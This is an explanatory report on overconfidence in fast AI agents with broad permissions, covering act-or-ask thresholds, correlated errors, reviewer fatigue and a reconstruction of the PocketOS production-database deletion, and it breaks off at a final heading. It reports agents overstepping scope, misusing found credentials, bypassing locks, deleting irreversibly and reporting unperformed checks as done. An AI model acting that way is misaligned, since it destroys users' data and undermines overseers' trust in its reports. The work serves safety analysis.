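# Calibration failures in fast autonomous AI systems with delegated authority, and how to study them

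## Confidence, speed and delegated authority

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through several steps, using tools that can change files, accounts or other systems. Most current agents run on large language models, which generate text, including commands. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that such systems plan over long sequences of actions with only limited or intermittent human oversight. An agent can do serious damage without any hostile purpose if it treats a false belief as certain, acts on it before anyone checks, and has permission to do something irreversible.

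Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up the old test files in a project. The agent lists the folders and finds one named `checkout-test`. The name fits the request, so the agent deletes the folder and reports a second later that the clean-up is complete. The folder held the only records of a trial with paying customers. A colleague had named it that because the company was testing a new checkout page.

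A run is everything from the developer's instruction to the agent's closing message, and the trajectory is the full record of that run. If someone had stopped the agent just before the deletion and asked how likely the folder was to hold only test files, it might have answered 98%. An agent is well calibrated if such figures match how often it is right, so about 80% of the judgements to which it gives 80% should be correct. One bad deletion is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated agent that gives 98% each time will still delete about two wrong folders in every hundred. An agent is overconfident if, across many judgements, its average stated chance of success exceeds its actual success rate.

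Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. An agent that gives 90% confidence to every folder and is right on nine in ten has good calibration but no discrimination, so nobody can use its confidence to decide which folder to open first.

### Three kinds of confidence

The 98% would be stated confidence, a number or phrase that the model writes. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes two common ways to obtain it. The model either gives a probability along with its answer or rates an answer it is shown. Token probabilities come from inside the model, which writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every candidate for the next one. If the model assigns 0.7 to "yes" as the reply to "Is this a test folder?", its token confidence in that answer is 0.7. Outsiders cannot see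 these probabilities for many widely used models.

Implied confidence is how certain an agent would have to be for its action to make sense, whether or not it states any confidence. Deleting a folder without opening it is reasonable only if an error is very unlikely or would do very little harm. In the example, nobody asked the agent for a probability, and the trajectory contains a listing, a deletion and a closing message. The agent acted as if it were certain, but a researcher who collected only stated confidence would get no data from that run.

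These measures can disagree about the same answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to pass it on to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". Kumaran scored each kind of confidence by AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher figure than a randomly picked failure. A score of 0.5 is pure chance. Across four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.62 to 0.80, while stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. Stated confidence was clearly better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, right or wrong. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence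 shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the later choice but separated right from wrong answers hardly better than chance.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a readiness to commit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some support for this, finding that a model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained. It is less clear whether stated confidence or token probabilities better predict correctness. Earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are identical. It is safer to conclude that one measure cannot substitute for the other.

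The confidence implied by a model's decisions can differ widely from the confidence it states. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain, giving one point for a right answer and deducting up to 100 for a wrong one. At the 100-point penalty, answering improves a model's expected score only if it is about 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated 51% confidence on average, and at penalties of ten points or more, only 19% of its decisions were the best choice given its stated confidence.

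Confidence can still influence what models do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, manipulated it directly in Gemma 3 27B. Strengthening the internal pattern associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting it in the opposite direction made the model abstain more. Models in that study could also apply a confidence threshold stated in their instructions, whereas Wang and colleagues gave models only the penalty and left them to work out the threshold. One interpretation consistent with both results is that confidence affects whether models abstain, while the stakes barely do. However, neither team tested agents with tools, and the models in both studies are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

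The evidence here on actions, rather than answers, comes from a toy world. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small model, find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of the failures described, the model correctly reported in a separate query that its chosen direction was blocked, but made the move anyway. Three cases show that this can happen, but not how often. The same team found that the model's preferred move had typically settled about halfway through its written reasoning. When the text named a choice at all, it did so a median of 523 tokens after that point. Doubts that appear late in a trajectory may come too late to affect the action.

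### Two kinds of speed

An agent's speed can mean its rate of actions, such as commands per minute, or the time a person has to react before harm becomes permanent. An agent that rewrites a thousand source files in ten minutes has a very high rate of actions, but if the project keeps every earlier version, someone can restore the files the next morning. The agent in the example issued only two commands, but the second was an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo or can undo only with great difficulty, and it left no time for a person to react.

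The time available has to be compared with the intervention time, which runs from the first harmful action until someone or something has stopped the agent. Part of the intervention time depends on technology and part on human attention, which is harder to supply. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the idea of a span of control from the study of organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. They ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. Some users seem to have passed their limit. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported in June that a growing number of heavy users felt mentally exhausted from supervising several fast-moving agents at once.

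Giving people unlimited time to review an agent's actions does not by itself make their oversight reliable. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action, and the agent waits until the person answers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and were each shown one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. They had no time limit, but they blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most such prompts, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects.

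### Intended and available authority

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into parts. The word authority can refer to two quantities. The scope is what the user has authorised for the task at hand, which in the example is removing old test files. Delegated authority is everything the agent can do without further permission. The developer's account could delete any folder in the project, so the agent could too. The maximum loss, which engineers call the blast radius, is the most damage that one action can do under the permissions in force. It depends on what the agent can do, even when the request is modest.

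An agent's available authority often grows without anyone deciding that it should, for example when someone leaves a password in a file. Lim and Neo (2026) tested how agents handle this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took records of real programming sessions, let a second model play the user from some point onwards, and had the agent try to submit code with a credential that the server rejected. A colleague's valid credential sat in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent misused it in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. Even these low rates would be a concern for a company that runs thousands of sessions.

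The intended scope is usually vague as well, since few people list what an agent may touch before asking it to tidy up. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agent products a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was an old-looking backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the backup. On matched tasks in the wider study, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt listed what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that list.

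### Calibration failure and other causes of harm

The deletion of a folder is not enough to show why an agent deleted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons for a dangerous action: an honest mistake, overeager behaviour, instructions planted by an attacker, and a goal of the agent's own. In the original example, the agent made an honest mistake by taking customer records for test data. The mistake is part of a calibration failure if the agent's confidence in such judgements regularly exceeds its accuracy.

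The same deletion could have had three other causes. The agent might have correctly identified the customer records but knowingly exceeded its scope, deleting them because the disk was full and the clean-up could not finish otherwise. It might have obeyed a text file that an outsider had placed in the folder with an order to erase everything, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the folder might have contained logs of the agent's earlier errors, which the agent removed to avoid correction, a goal of its own. Better calibration about the folder's contents would have prevented the deletion only in the original case, while a barrier that blocks the deletion would have worked in all four. This is why Anthropic uses the same defence against all four causes. When it introduced that defence, the company wrote that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice.

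Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, worries more about planted instructions than about accidental damage. For someone studying calibration, it is harder to separate honest mistakes from overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond its scope while trying to help with the user's task. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action by what the agent did and what the user had authorised, not by what the agent believed. Their rates therefore include both agents that misjudged the scope and agents that disregarded it.

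An explicit rule can help to distinguish the two. In another test by Lim and Neo, the agent needed to edit a file that the system had locked, and all three models sometimes worked around the lock. When the researchers added a written prohibition to the project's standing instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. Misreading the user's wishes could explain the workarounds by the two models that stopped, but it is a poor explanation for Kimi K3's behaviour.

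Real cases can have more than one of these causes. In one that Anthropic lists, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent showed too much confidence when it treated a guess as a fact. There was also a problem of authority, because the user had never named that job and it might have belonged to someone else. An investigator who attributes the case to only one of these causes will miss the remedy for the other.

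### How much autonomy agents have in late 2026

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. During 2026, ordinary practice moved towards the observer end. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started by default in a mode where a separate model does most of the approving, allowing or blocking each action before it runs. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. By Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning.

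Reliability on real work has not obviously kept pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary by Naam, examines data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates extrapolated from benchmarks had suggested tasks 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and work inside an AI company may be harder than most. A failed task is also not necessarily harmful. But for jobs that run overnight, the same data would imply a success rate well below 80%.

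## How the three factors combine to cause harm

Whether 98% confidence is enough to delete a folder depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the agent could ask first. A short calculation combines these quantities and shows why a small error in confidence can cause substantial harm.

### Acting or asking

Let p be the chance that the action is right, G its value if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay. Assume for now that asking always secures the right result. Acting then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, while asking is worth G − c. Acting is better only if

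(1 − p)(G + L) < c.

The left side is the expected shortfall from acting, meaning the chance of an error multiplied by the gap between the right result and the wrong one.

Suppose that an agent gains 1 point for deleting a real test folder, loses 1,000 for deleting customer records and loses 2 for asking a question. It should act without asking only if its chance of error is below 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, so it should ask even when it is 98% confident. If the agent puts its chance of error at 0.1%, it expects to lose about 1 point by acting alone, relative to deleting the right folder. That is less than the 2 points it would lose by asking, so it acts. If the true chance of error is 2%, the expected loss is about 20 points, ten times the loss from asking. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* calls this error "missed support", meaning that the agent acts alone although help would have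 improved the result.

Underconfidence does much less harm. An agent that estimates a 2% chance of error when the true figure is 0.1% asks needlessly and wastes about 1, whereas the overconfident agent loses about 18 more than it would by asking.

These figures apply only if somebody needs the clean-up done. If the agent could leave the folder alone without losing anything, giving up 2 for a result worth 1 would make no sense. It should then act only if its chance of error is below 1 in 1,001, and otherwise do nothing.

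The threshold is much older than AI agents. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, trace it to the value of information, a decision theory concept that measures how much it is worth to learn something before choosing. They use a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must pick a repair. The penalty for a wrong repair is 10 more than for a right one, and the penalty for asking a person is 3. If the person always knew the cause, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 70% likely to be right. The simulated person names the right cause only 80% of the time, which lowers the threshold to about 59%. If the penalty for asking rises to 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna tested six small open models, and none sensibly adjusted how often it asked to the penalty for asking.

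An agent can often check for itself before asking a person. In the folder example, it could have opened the folder with almost no effort. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person whose attention is limited. In one worked case, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

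### How much goes wrong before anyone steps in

A fast agent chooses between acting and asking many times before a person can correct it. Suppose it takes 10 actions a minute and people need 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent. It takes 300 actions in that time. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is 3, and the chance of more than ten is less than 1 in 1,000.

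If the agent instead applies a single rule to the whole job, such as treating any folder with "test" in its name as disposable, a 1% chance that the rule is false is a 1% chance that all 300 actions are wrong. The mean is still 3 errors per half-hour, but on average 99 half-hours in 100 have no errors and the other has 300. A company may not survive 300 bad deletions, even if it can recover from three.

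The shared error also comes with less warning. When errors are independent, about 95% of half-hours contain at least one, so the people in charge soon learn that the agent makes mistakes. With the shared rule, there is a 60% chance that 50 half-hours in a row pass without an error. If the actions are reversible, however, undoing 300 identical changes can be easier than finding three unrelated ones.

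Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates repeated exposure, where more steps give more chances for an error, from contamination, where an agent keeps a false result and uses it again. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) labelled errors in the logs of 163 coding-agent sessions and found that knowing about earlier errors improved forecasts of later ones. A second dataset, with 950 benchmark runs, gave a similar result. The team calls the analysis exploratory, and the coding sessions used for the test contained only 52 errors. Errors could also cluster because some sessions are harder than others, without one error causing the next.

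The harm can extend beyond one run because thousands of users may run the same model, and a misconception in that model can affect all of them at once. Agents can also pass mistakes to each other. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a misread intention can spread quickly down a chain of agents if each passes on the work without questioning it.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee simulated a fleet of 256 agents and calculated the reserve needed to cover losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. The reserve was $153 per agent when the agents were independent and $782 when they were all built on one model. The parameters are illustrative, so the fivefold difference illustrates the effect of sharing a model and is not an estimate for any real fleet.

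Mixing models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The study covered answers to exam questions rather than actions by agents, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

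Programs written by agents show a similar pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 programs, all written to the same specification, on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. However, that benchmark compared the vote with the best model, whereas Ron and colleagues compared it with an average program. A vote protects against having picked a poor model but cannot correct an error that most of the models share.

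The same difficulty affects an automatic reviewer, such as the model that approves actions in Claude Code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) models the chance that an error gets through as the product of the agent's and reviewer's error rates plus the covariance of their errors, which is positive if both systems find the same cases hard. Suppose the agent errs in 1% of actions and the reviewer misses 10% of errors planted as a test. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of actions are errors that get through. If the reviewer misses half of the agent's own errors because the two share blind spots, 0.5% are. Ghanem proposes measuring dependence by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on planted errors. The result here is 5, and a value of 1 would indicate independence.

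### Irreversible actions, permissions and long tasks

The half-hour delay mattered because harm accumulated during it. When the harm is a single irreversible deletion, the first action causes the whole loss, so a faster intervention afterward would save nothing. Only a check or limit in place before the deletion can help.

Nagaraj and Lee cover both cases in one model. Monitoring can contain gradual harm if detection and reaction together take less time than the harm needs to reach a set limit. In their example, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds detects the drift and reacts in about 3.55 seconds. By the same formula, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes.

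In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an instantaneous irreversible action has the same probability of causing disaster under every monitoring scheme. This result depends on the assumption that monitoring cannot change how often the agent attempts the action. That assumption is too strong when smaller errors come first, because stopping the agent after several of them might prevent the large one. It is reasonable in the folder example, where the deletion was only the agent's second command. Nagaraj and Lee also note that a mandatory delay before an action takes effect gives people time to interrupt it.

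Permissions reduce L directly, because L cannot exceed the maximum loss they allow. Suppose the agent can delete only folders that have a backup, so a wrong deletion costs 10 instead of 1,000. The threshold for acting rises from 0.2% to about 18%. An agent with a true error rate of 2% now has an expected shortfall of 0.22 and should act. It may still believe that its error rate is 0.1%, but that false belief no longer leads it to the wrong decision. Tight permissions are therefore especially useful when nobody knows how well calibrated the agent is.

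A rough estimate of the expected harm before intervention is the product of actions per minute, minutes until the agent stops, chance of error per action and loss per error. This estimate can be too low if the factors rise together. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, an attacker makes harmful actions more frequent, harder to reverse and wider in reach at the same time. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838, but the true figure is $1,775. Mistakes made without an attacker may follow a similar pattern, because an agent is probably most likely to misjudge old, undocumented systems, which are also the least likely to have working backups.

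Errors also build up over a long task. If a job needs 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 37% (0.99^100). With 200 steps, it falls to about 13%. An agent can be perfectly calibrated about every step and still be badly overconfident about the whole job.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and none are repaired. If one false belief caused all the errors, 99% of jobs would succeed and the other 1% would go wrong at every step. An agent that notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors would finish about 90% of the 100-step jobs correctly. How many errors an agent can fix depends on the work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, observe that programming errors surface quickly, whereas long-range planning has no ready standard of correctness and early errors compound over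 every later step.

### Why the chosen action is riskier than it looks

Agents often compare several options and take the one that looks best, which can cause more errors than choosing at random. Suppose an agent needs disk space, and 5% of the folders it could delete are vital. The vital folders hold live databases, so they are also the largest, and the agent cannot tell them from old logs. If it deletes a folder at random, it has a 5% chance of deleting a vital one. If it picks ten folders at random and deletes the largest, the chance rises to about 40%, because a single vital folder among the ten is enough to cause the error.

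That case is extreme, because what makes the folder dangerous to delete also makes it attractive. Ordinary noise has a milder effect, known as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The best-looking option may be good, but it has probably also been lucky. Its measured result therefore overstates its future performance on average, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains for experiments.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the effect for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one unit, and the test's errors average zero with a standard deviation of one unit. The change passes only if its test score is more than one unit too high, which happens about 16% of the time. When such a change passes, its score is too high by about 1.53 units on average.

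Having the agent ask for approval only when its confidence is below a threshold has a similar effect. The agent asks about actions it underrates and goes ahead with those it overrates, so its estimates can be right on average but too high for the actions that nobody reviews. One remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the usual success rate for similar actions, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. The agent would not need this correction if its confidence were already calibrated to account for all the options it had compared.

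Researchers overlook the problem too. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that 53 of the 55 *Management Science* papers they examined evaluated their decision rules with a method open to the winner's curse.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The danger of speed depends on how many harmful actions a system can take between one effective check and the next. Speed is not harmful in itself, because software can also check and repair things quickly. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of the affected data before any destructive action so that it can restore the earlier state, but it cannot recall a sent email. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) adds that an action may do serious harm before anyone can compensate for it. For example, a customer may be unable to pay rent while waiting for a refund.

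Asking also fails when the reviewer misses the error. If a reviewer catches only a share s of errors, acting without asking is better whenever s(1 − p)(G + L) is below c. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, s fell to about 0.05 after 50 or more prompts. With that value and a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is about 20 from acting and about 21 from asking. Acting is better here only because the reviewer catches so few errors, so the sensible response is to improve the review or reduce L.

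Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to conclude that a guard that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. The study did not test human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises some evidence from an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects that gave no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change.

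Losses are often hard to estimate. If L could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the threshold in the first example could be anywhere from 2% to 0.02%. The agent's own estimate of L is unlikely to resolve this uncertainty, because an agent that mistakes customer records for test data will probably underestimate both the chance of an error and the resulting loss.

Nagaraj and Lee set limits on some losses that no benefit can outweigh, so they don't have to assign those losses a value. They also show that a limit allowing a small probability of loss may still allow many losses. In their simulation, even the most intensive human review leaves a 0.066% chance of an irreversible disaster per session, or about 660 disasters a year at a million sessions a year. They therefore argue for making the actions that cause such disasters impossible.

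Finally, the inequality doesn't specify whose values G and L represent. An agent that places no value on customer records will set L to zero. With G at 1 and c at 2, it will never ask, however accurate its estimate of p. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) partly addresses this problem with a model in which an agent that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off, provided the person is fairly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that this reason weakens if the agent is too certain of the person's wishes and knows the person is irrational. An agent therefore needs to be well calibrated about what people want as well as about facts such as the contents of a folder.

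### How the published models compare

Several formal models treat parts of this problem, and they differ most in how they handle delay and linked errors.

| Model | Question it addresses | Delay in noticing errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and Krishna | Should a robot act, ask or consult a sensor? | Not included | Not included |
| *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | What share of actions can go without review? | Not included | Errors spread through unreviewed actions |
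| Yan and colleagues | When should control pass between person and agent? | Assumes prompt detection | Past errors raise the rate of later ones |
| Nagaraj and Lee | When can monitoring contain the harm? | Included | Shared models and contagion between agents |
| Ghanem | How often does an error escape a checker? | Not included | Agent and checker fail on the same cases |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simplest rule for deciding what share of a stream of actions to leave unreviewed. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best share is 78%. If the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the best share falls to 8%, and once it exceeds the review cost, people should review everything. These numbers come from assumed parameters. The share falls steeply between the first two cases because errors in the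 paper's model spread through other unreviewed actions.

Yan and colleagues let the amount of supervision change over time. In their simulations, runs that started under AI control spent 0.9% of the time under human control when past errors had half the baseline influence on later ones. The share was 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. Because the supervisor in this model learns of errors promptly, the results are of little use for judging an agent that can do most of its damage before anyone notices. Nagaraj and Lee include a delay in noticing errors, but their agents have fixed rates of harmful action and do not use their own confidence to decide whether to ask. Applying these models to an overconfident agent would require adding the gap between its estimated and actual error rates, which were 0.1% and 2% in the first example.

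## Reconstructing an incident

One incident cannot supply an error rate, but it can show which belief was false, how that belief survived until the agent acted on it, and why the agent was able to do so much harm. The investigation has seven steps:

1. Preserve the logs. Save the full trajectory, the user's instructions, any standing rules, the exact model version and the logs of every outside system that the agent touched.
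2. Build a timeline. Give each event a time and a source, and note where the sources conflict.
3. State the false belief in one sentence that someone could have checked before the action.
4. Find where the belief entered, meaning the earliest step at which the agent wrote it down or acted as if it were true.
5. List the evidence against it. Separate what the agent had already seen from what it could have looked up.
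6. List the permissions that let the belief cause damage, including any that the user did not know about.
7. Ask which single change would have prevented the harm if everything else had stayed the same.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* records failed runs under similar headings. One of its findings shows why the logs must cover more than the agents' own messages. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labels published with the runs attribute all 25 failures to one of the agents.

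### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells booking and payment software to car rental companies. In April 2026 an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud provider.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from two interested parties. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the view of PocketOS's founder a day after the event. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's view. Neither account includes the agent's full trajectory.

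According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered login credentials that did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It then found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed users to delete live storage. The agent used it to send a single deletion command, which took nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and Railway's backups of the volume, so the backups were lost too.

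Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April, which makes it 24 April 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) gives the same date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives 27 April, which probably reflects the date of the news coverage.

Accounts of the instruction differ more. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that the team asked the agent to resolve a minor problem in staging. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes the task as fixing the credential mismatch itself. Crane, the only one of these writers with direct knowledge, says the agent encountered the mismatch during its task. Crane's post does not quote the prompt, so the best-supported version is a routine staging task with no request to delete anything. Abdelwahab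 agrees that nobody asked for a deletion.

The difference affects the diagnosis. If the team asked the agent to fix the mismatch, it chose a terrible method for an authorised job. In Crane's version, the repair itself may have been out of scope.

*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the announcement of the recovery and completes the timeline.

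| When | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume | Crane |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X | Crane |
| Saturday 25 April, morning | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them | Crane |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway cannot say whether it can recover the rest | Crane |
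| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data | Tom's Hardware |

The timeline helps correct some of the coverage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD entry report a 30-hour outage. Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time that had passed without a clear answer from Railway. By then, PocketOS's customers were working again with gaps in their data. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, whereas Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Techzine's version fits the situation before 27 April.

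The recovery also reduced the harm. On Saturday, three months of bookings appeared to be lost. By Monday, the harm was about three days of disruption and a great deal of manual work, as PocketOS had been helping its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### The false belief and where it entered

The agent probably believed, wrongly, that deleting the volume would affect only the staging environment. It could have checked this by looking up which environment the volume served. Its command contained the volume's identifier but nothing to limit the deletion to staging. The agent may have thought that the volume belonged to staging or that the token worked only there, or it may not have considered the question.

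The full trajectory would help distinguish these possibilities. It would show where the agent got the identifier and whether the surrounding text named an environment. If the agent read the word "production" there and went ahead, it ignored a warning, but if the text named no environment, the agent guessed.

Investigators can easily start looking too late in a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. For each run, a separate copy of Anthropic's Claude, a language model, read the full record and annotated it using a form. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Human annotators had previously marked the step that decided the outcome in 88 of the runs. In 37 of those, Claude placed the origin of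 the error before that step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

In 42% of the runs, the error began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent asserted something it had never observed, such as the result of a check it had not carried out.

Another example in the same paper shows that the end of a run can be misleading. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only those turns might blame a slow colleague and miss the agent's false belief, formed much earlier, that Turner had received the question.

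### Evidence that the agent could have used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified.

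An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying belief.

The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show whether successful runs contain just as much ignored evidence. The annotating model also had each run's outcome, and hindsight can make an early warning look clearer than it was. No human annotators repeated the work, but as a partial check the team compared the origins with the steps that people had marked as decisive, and 59% were within one step. The runs also took place in sandboxes, where agents could do little damage to outside systems.

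For PocketOS, the public evidence shows what the agent could have looked up but not what it had already seen. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that the deletion command permanently removes the volume and its data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway customer (antjanlaban, 2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API, which programs use, was immediate and permanent. The dashboard, the website people use, allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion.

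The agent would have learned from these warnings that a mistake could be permanent, but not which environment its volume served. It needed to look up the volume to find that out. Even a small doubt would have justified looking, because the possible loss was so much larger than the effort.

### Permissions and the change that would have prevented the harm

The agent could read a file unrelated to its task, and that file contained a working token with access to the whole Railway account. Railway's API then carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation.

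Crane writes that nobody can restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. His list includes no ordinary token that permits only one kind of operation, so a token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete live storage.

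| Single change | Likely effect on this incident |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up which environment the volume serves | No deletion, provided that the agent heeds the answer |
| The agent asks before deleting | Probably no deletion, since nobody wanted one |
| The token works only in staging | Railway rejects the command |
| Deletions through the API take effect after 48 hours | The agent requests the deletion, but PocketOS can cancel it |
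| PocketOS keeps its own recent backup elsewhere | The deletion goes through, but PocketOS can restore most of the data the same day |

Several of these changes would have been enough on their own, so none of the missing safeguards was the sole cause. The first two depend on the agent doubting its guess, which it failed to do. The delay would have worked whatever the agent believed, and Railway introduced it within days.

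The last row needs a qualification, because Railway kept separate copies of the data for disaster recovery. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion command made the backups look unavailable. The copies presumably saved the data, but they did not help the rental companies that Saturday because nobody at PocketOS knew whether Railway could restore it.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

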